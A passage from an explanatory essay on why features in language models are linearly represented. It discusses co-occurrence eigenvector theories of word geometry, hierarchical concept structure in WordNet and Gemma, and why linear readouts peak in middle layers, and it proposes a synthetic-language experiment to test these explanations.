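One eigenvector gives all the seasons the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with an eigenvalue of 1.2. Using them as coordinates puts the seasons in order around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The last eigenvector alternates between 1 and −1 and has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so it adds a slight ripple. With more points, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines of increasing frequency.

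Years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error for evenly spaced points on a circle. If a probe uses the r strongest directions, its squared error falls roughly as 1/r, or as 1/√r for a position on a map. This would explain how linear probes can recover latitude and longitude even if a model has no single direction for either.

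The proofs apply to word embeddings. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, months, years and US states were arranged much as predicted. Karkada and colleagues also found good agreement between the predictions and vectors inside large language models, although the theory doesn't describe how transformers learn.

They tested the cause more directly in word embeddings by deleting all co-occurrences between months from the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also depends on the season, so a month's associations with them are enough to place it on the circle. This didn't work with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". Showing that the same holds for transformers would require training a language model on altered text.

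Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the approach to categories. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific, and words that are closer in the tree tend to occur together more often. For organisms, Nava and Wyart modelled the association between words that are d steps apart as

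1.967 exp(−1.235d)

"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", so their association is 0.166. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, with an association of 0.014. If we consider only "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of

1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.10

The pattern that separates birds from fish has an eigenvalue of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, so the broader distinction comes first. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any evenly branching binary tree in which association is positive and falls with distance.

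They found the predicted order in word2vec-style vectors and in the unembedding of Gemma 2B, where the match was much better than with shuffled labels. They didn't test vectors from the model's layers.

Park and co-authors had earlier explained such hierarchies by their function. Turning a bird into a fish shouldn't change whether it is an animal, so the vector from "animal" to "bird" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal". Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they calculated from co-occurrence alone. They conclude that the geometry may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". Their results show that function isn't needed to produce the geometry, but ruling out any influence of function on Gemma would require changing what the model uses the categories for during training.

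### Convenience for later layers

Later layers can pick out a linear feature in one step, so training may favor such features. Lee and colleagues trace the idea that networks tend to retrieve information with little computation to a note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), and call it largely speculative. The same collection calls the linear representation hypothesis one of the team's most fundamental assumptions, but one not known to be true.

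Training seems most likely to make a feature linear when many later layers use it, because each of those layers would need extra neurons to decode a nonlinear representation.

Sparse autoencoders provide little evidence on this question. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), they get broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers. A good score therefore doesn't show that training created the features. Steering is better evidence, because a random model has no sensible behaviour to steer.

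### Why the middle layers?

The theorems about next-token training suggest that directions should be clearest at the end of the network, not in the middle. But Lee and colleagues report that researchers found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer.

Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of features. The theorems are about differences between possible next tokens, such as "queen" and "king". Many of the middle-layer studies looked for properties of a whole passage, such as truth or political views. The final vector only has to determine the next token, so it can drop a property that will matter ten words later. Attention heads at later positions can still get that property from an earlier layer.

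The residual stream could also carry final-layer structure backwards. Suppose that a linear map plus a constant approximates the remaining layers, so that h_last ≈ A h_mid + b. Then

w · h_last ≈ (Aᵀw) · h_mid + w · b

Any linear readout at the end therefore has a counterpart in the middle. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) reports that linear maps predict the later vectors of GPT-2 and BERT better than using the earlier vectors unchanged. The map A may also lose information, in which case a probe would work better in the middle than at the end. But if the approximation were exact from the first layer on, probes would work best at the first layer. The approximation therefore can't explain why readouts improve on the way to the middle, which requires the early layers to compute something nonlinear.

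Text statistics can explain why token embeddings already have linear structure, but not how that structure changes with context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the month vectors became more circular from layer to layer. Othello-GPT is harder to explain this way because who owns a disc depends on the whole sequence of moves. Counting which pairs of moves occur together isn't enough to determine ownership, yet the model has a direction that represents it.

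Convenience does predict a peak in the middle. The early layers haven't computed the feature yet, and near the end few layers are left to read it. A version of the gradient-descent argument might apply there too, because attention weights are also a softmax of dot products:

log (A_ij / A_ik) = q_i · (k_j − k_k)

If a head has to attend to one kind of token and ignore another, training might align the differences between their keys. The proof by Jiang and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it relies on the training text to fix the target probabilities, and the text doesn't specify where a head should attend.

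Training the same transformer from scratch on three versions of an artificial language could separate these explanations. Every text would have a yes-or-no property, such as being set in winter. In the first version, once the text establishes the property, it affects the next token. In the second, it affects only a much later token. In the third, it affects the next token, but it is the exclusive-or of two earlier words, so neither word alone occurs more often with winter words. One would then measure linear readout and steering at every layer, at the position where the text establishes the property.

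If the direction comes from the output layer, it should be missing at that position in the second version, because the next token doesn't depend on the property. If it comes from the needs of later layers, it should appear in the middle layers and fade towards the last ones. If it comes from pairwise co-occurrence, it should be missing in the third version. The experiment would need an untrained transformer as a control, because random layers can make an exclusive-or linearly readable by accident. A more direct test of convenience would be to restrict how many later layers can attend to that position and see whether the direction weakens when only one can.
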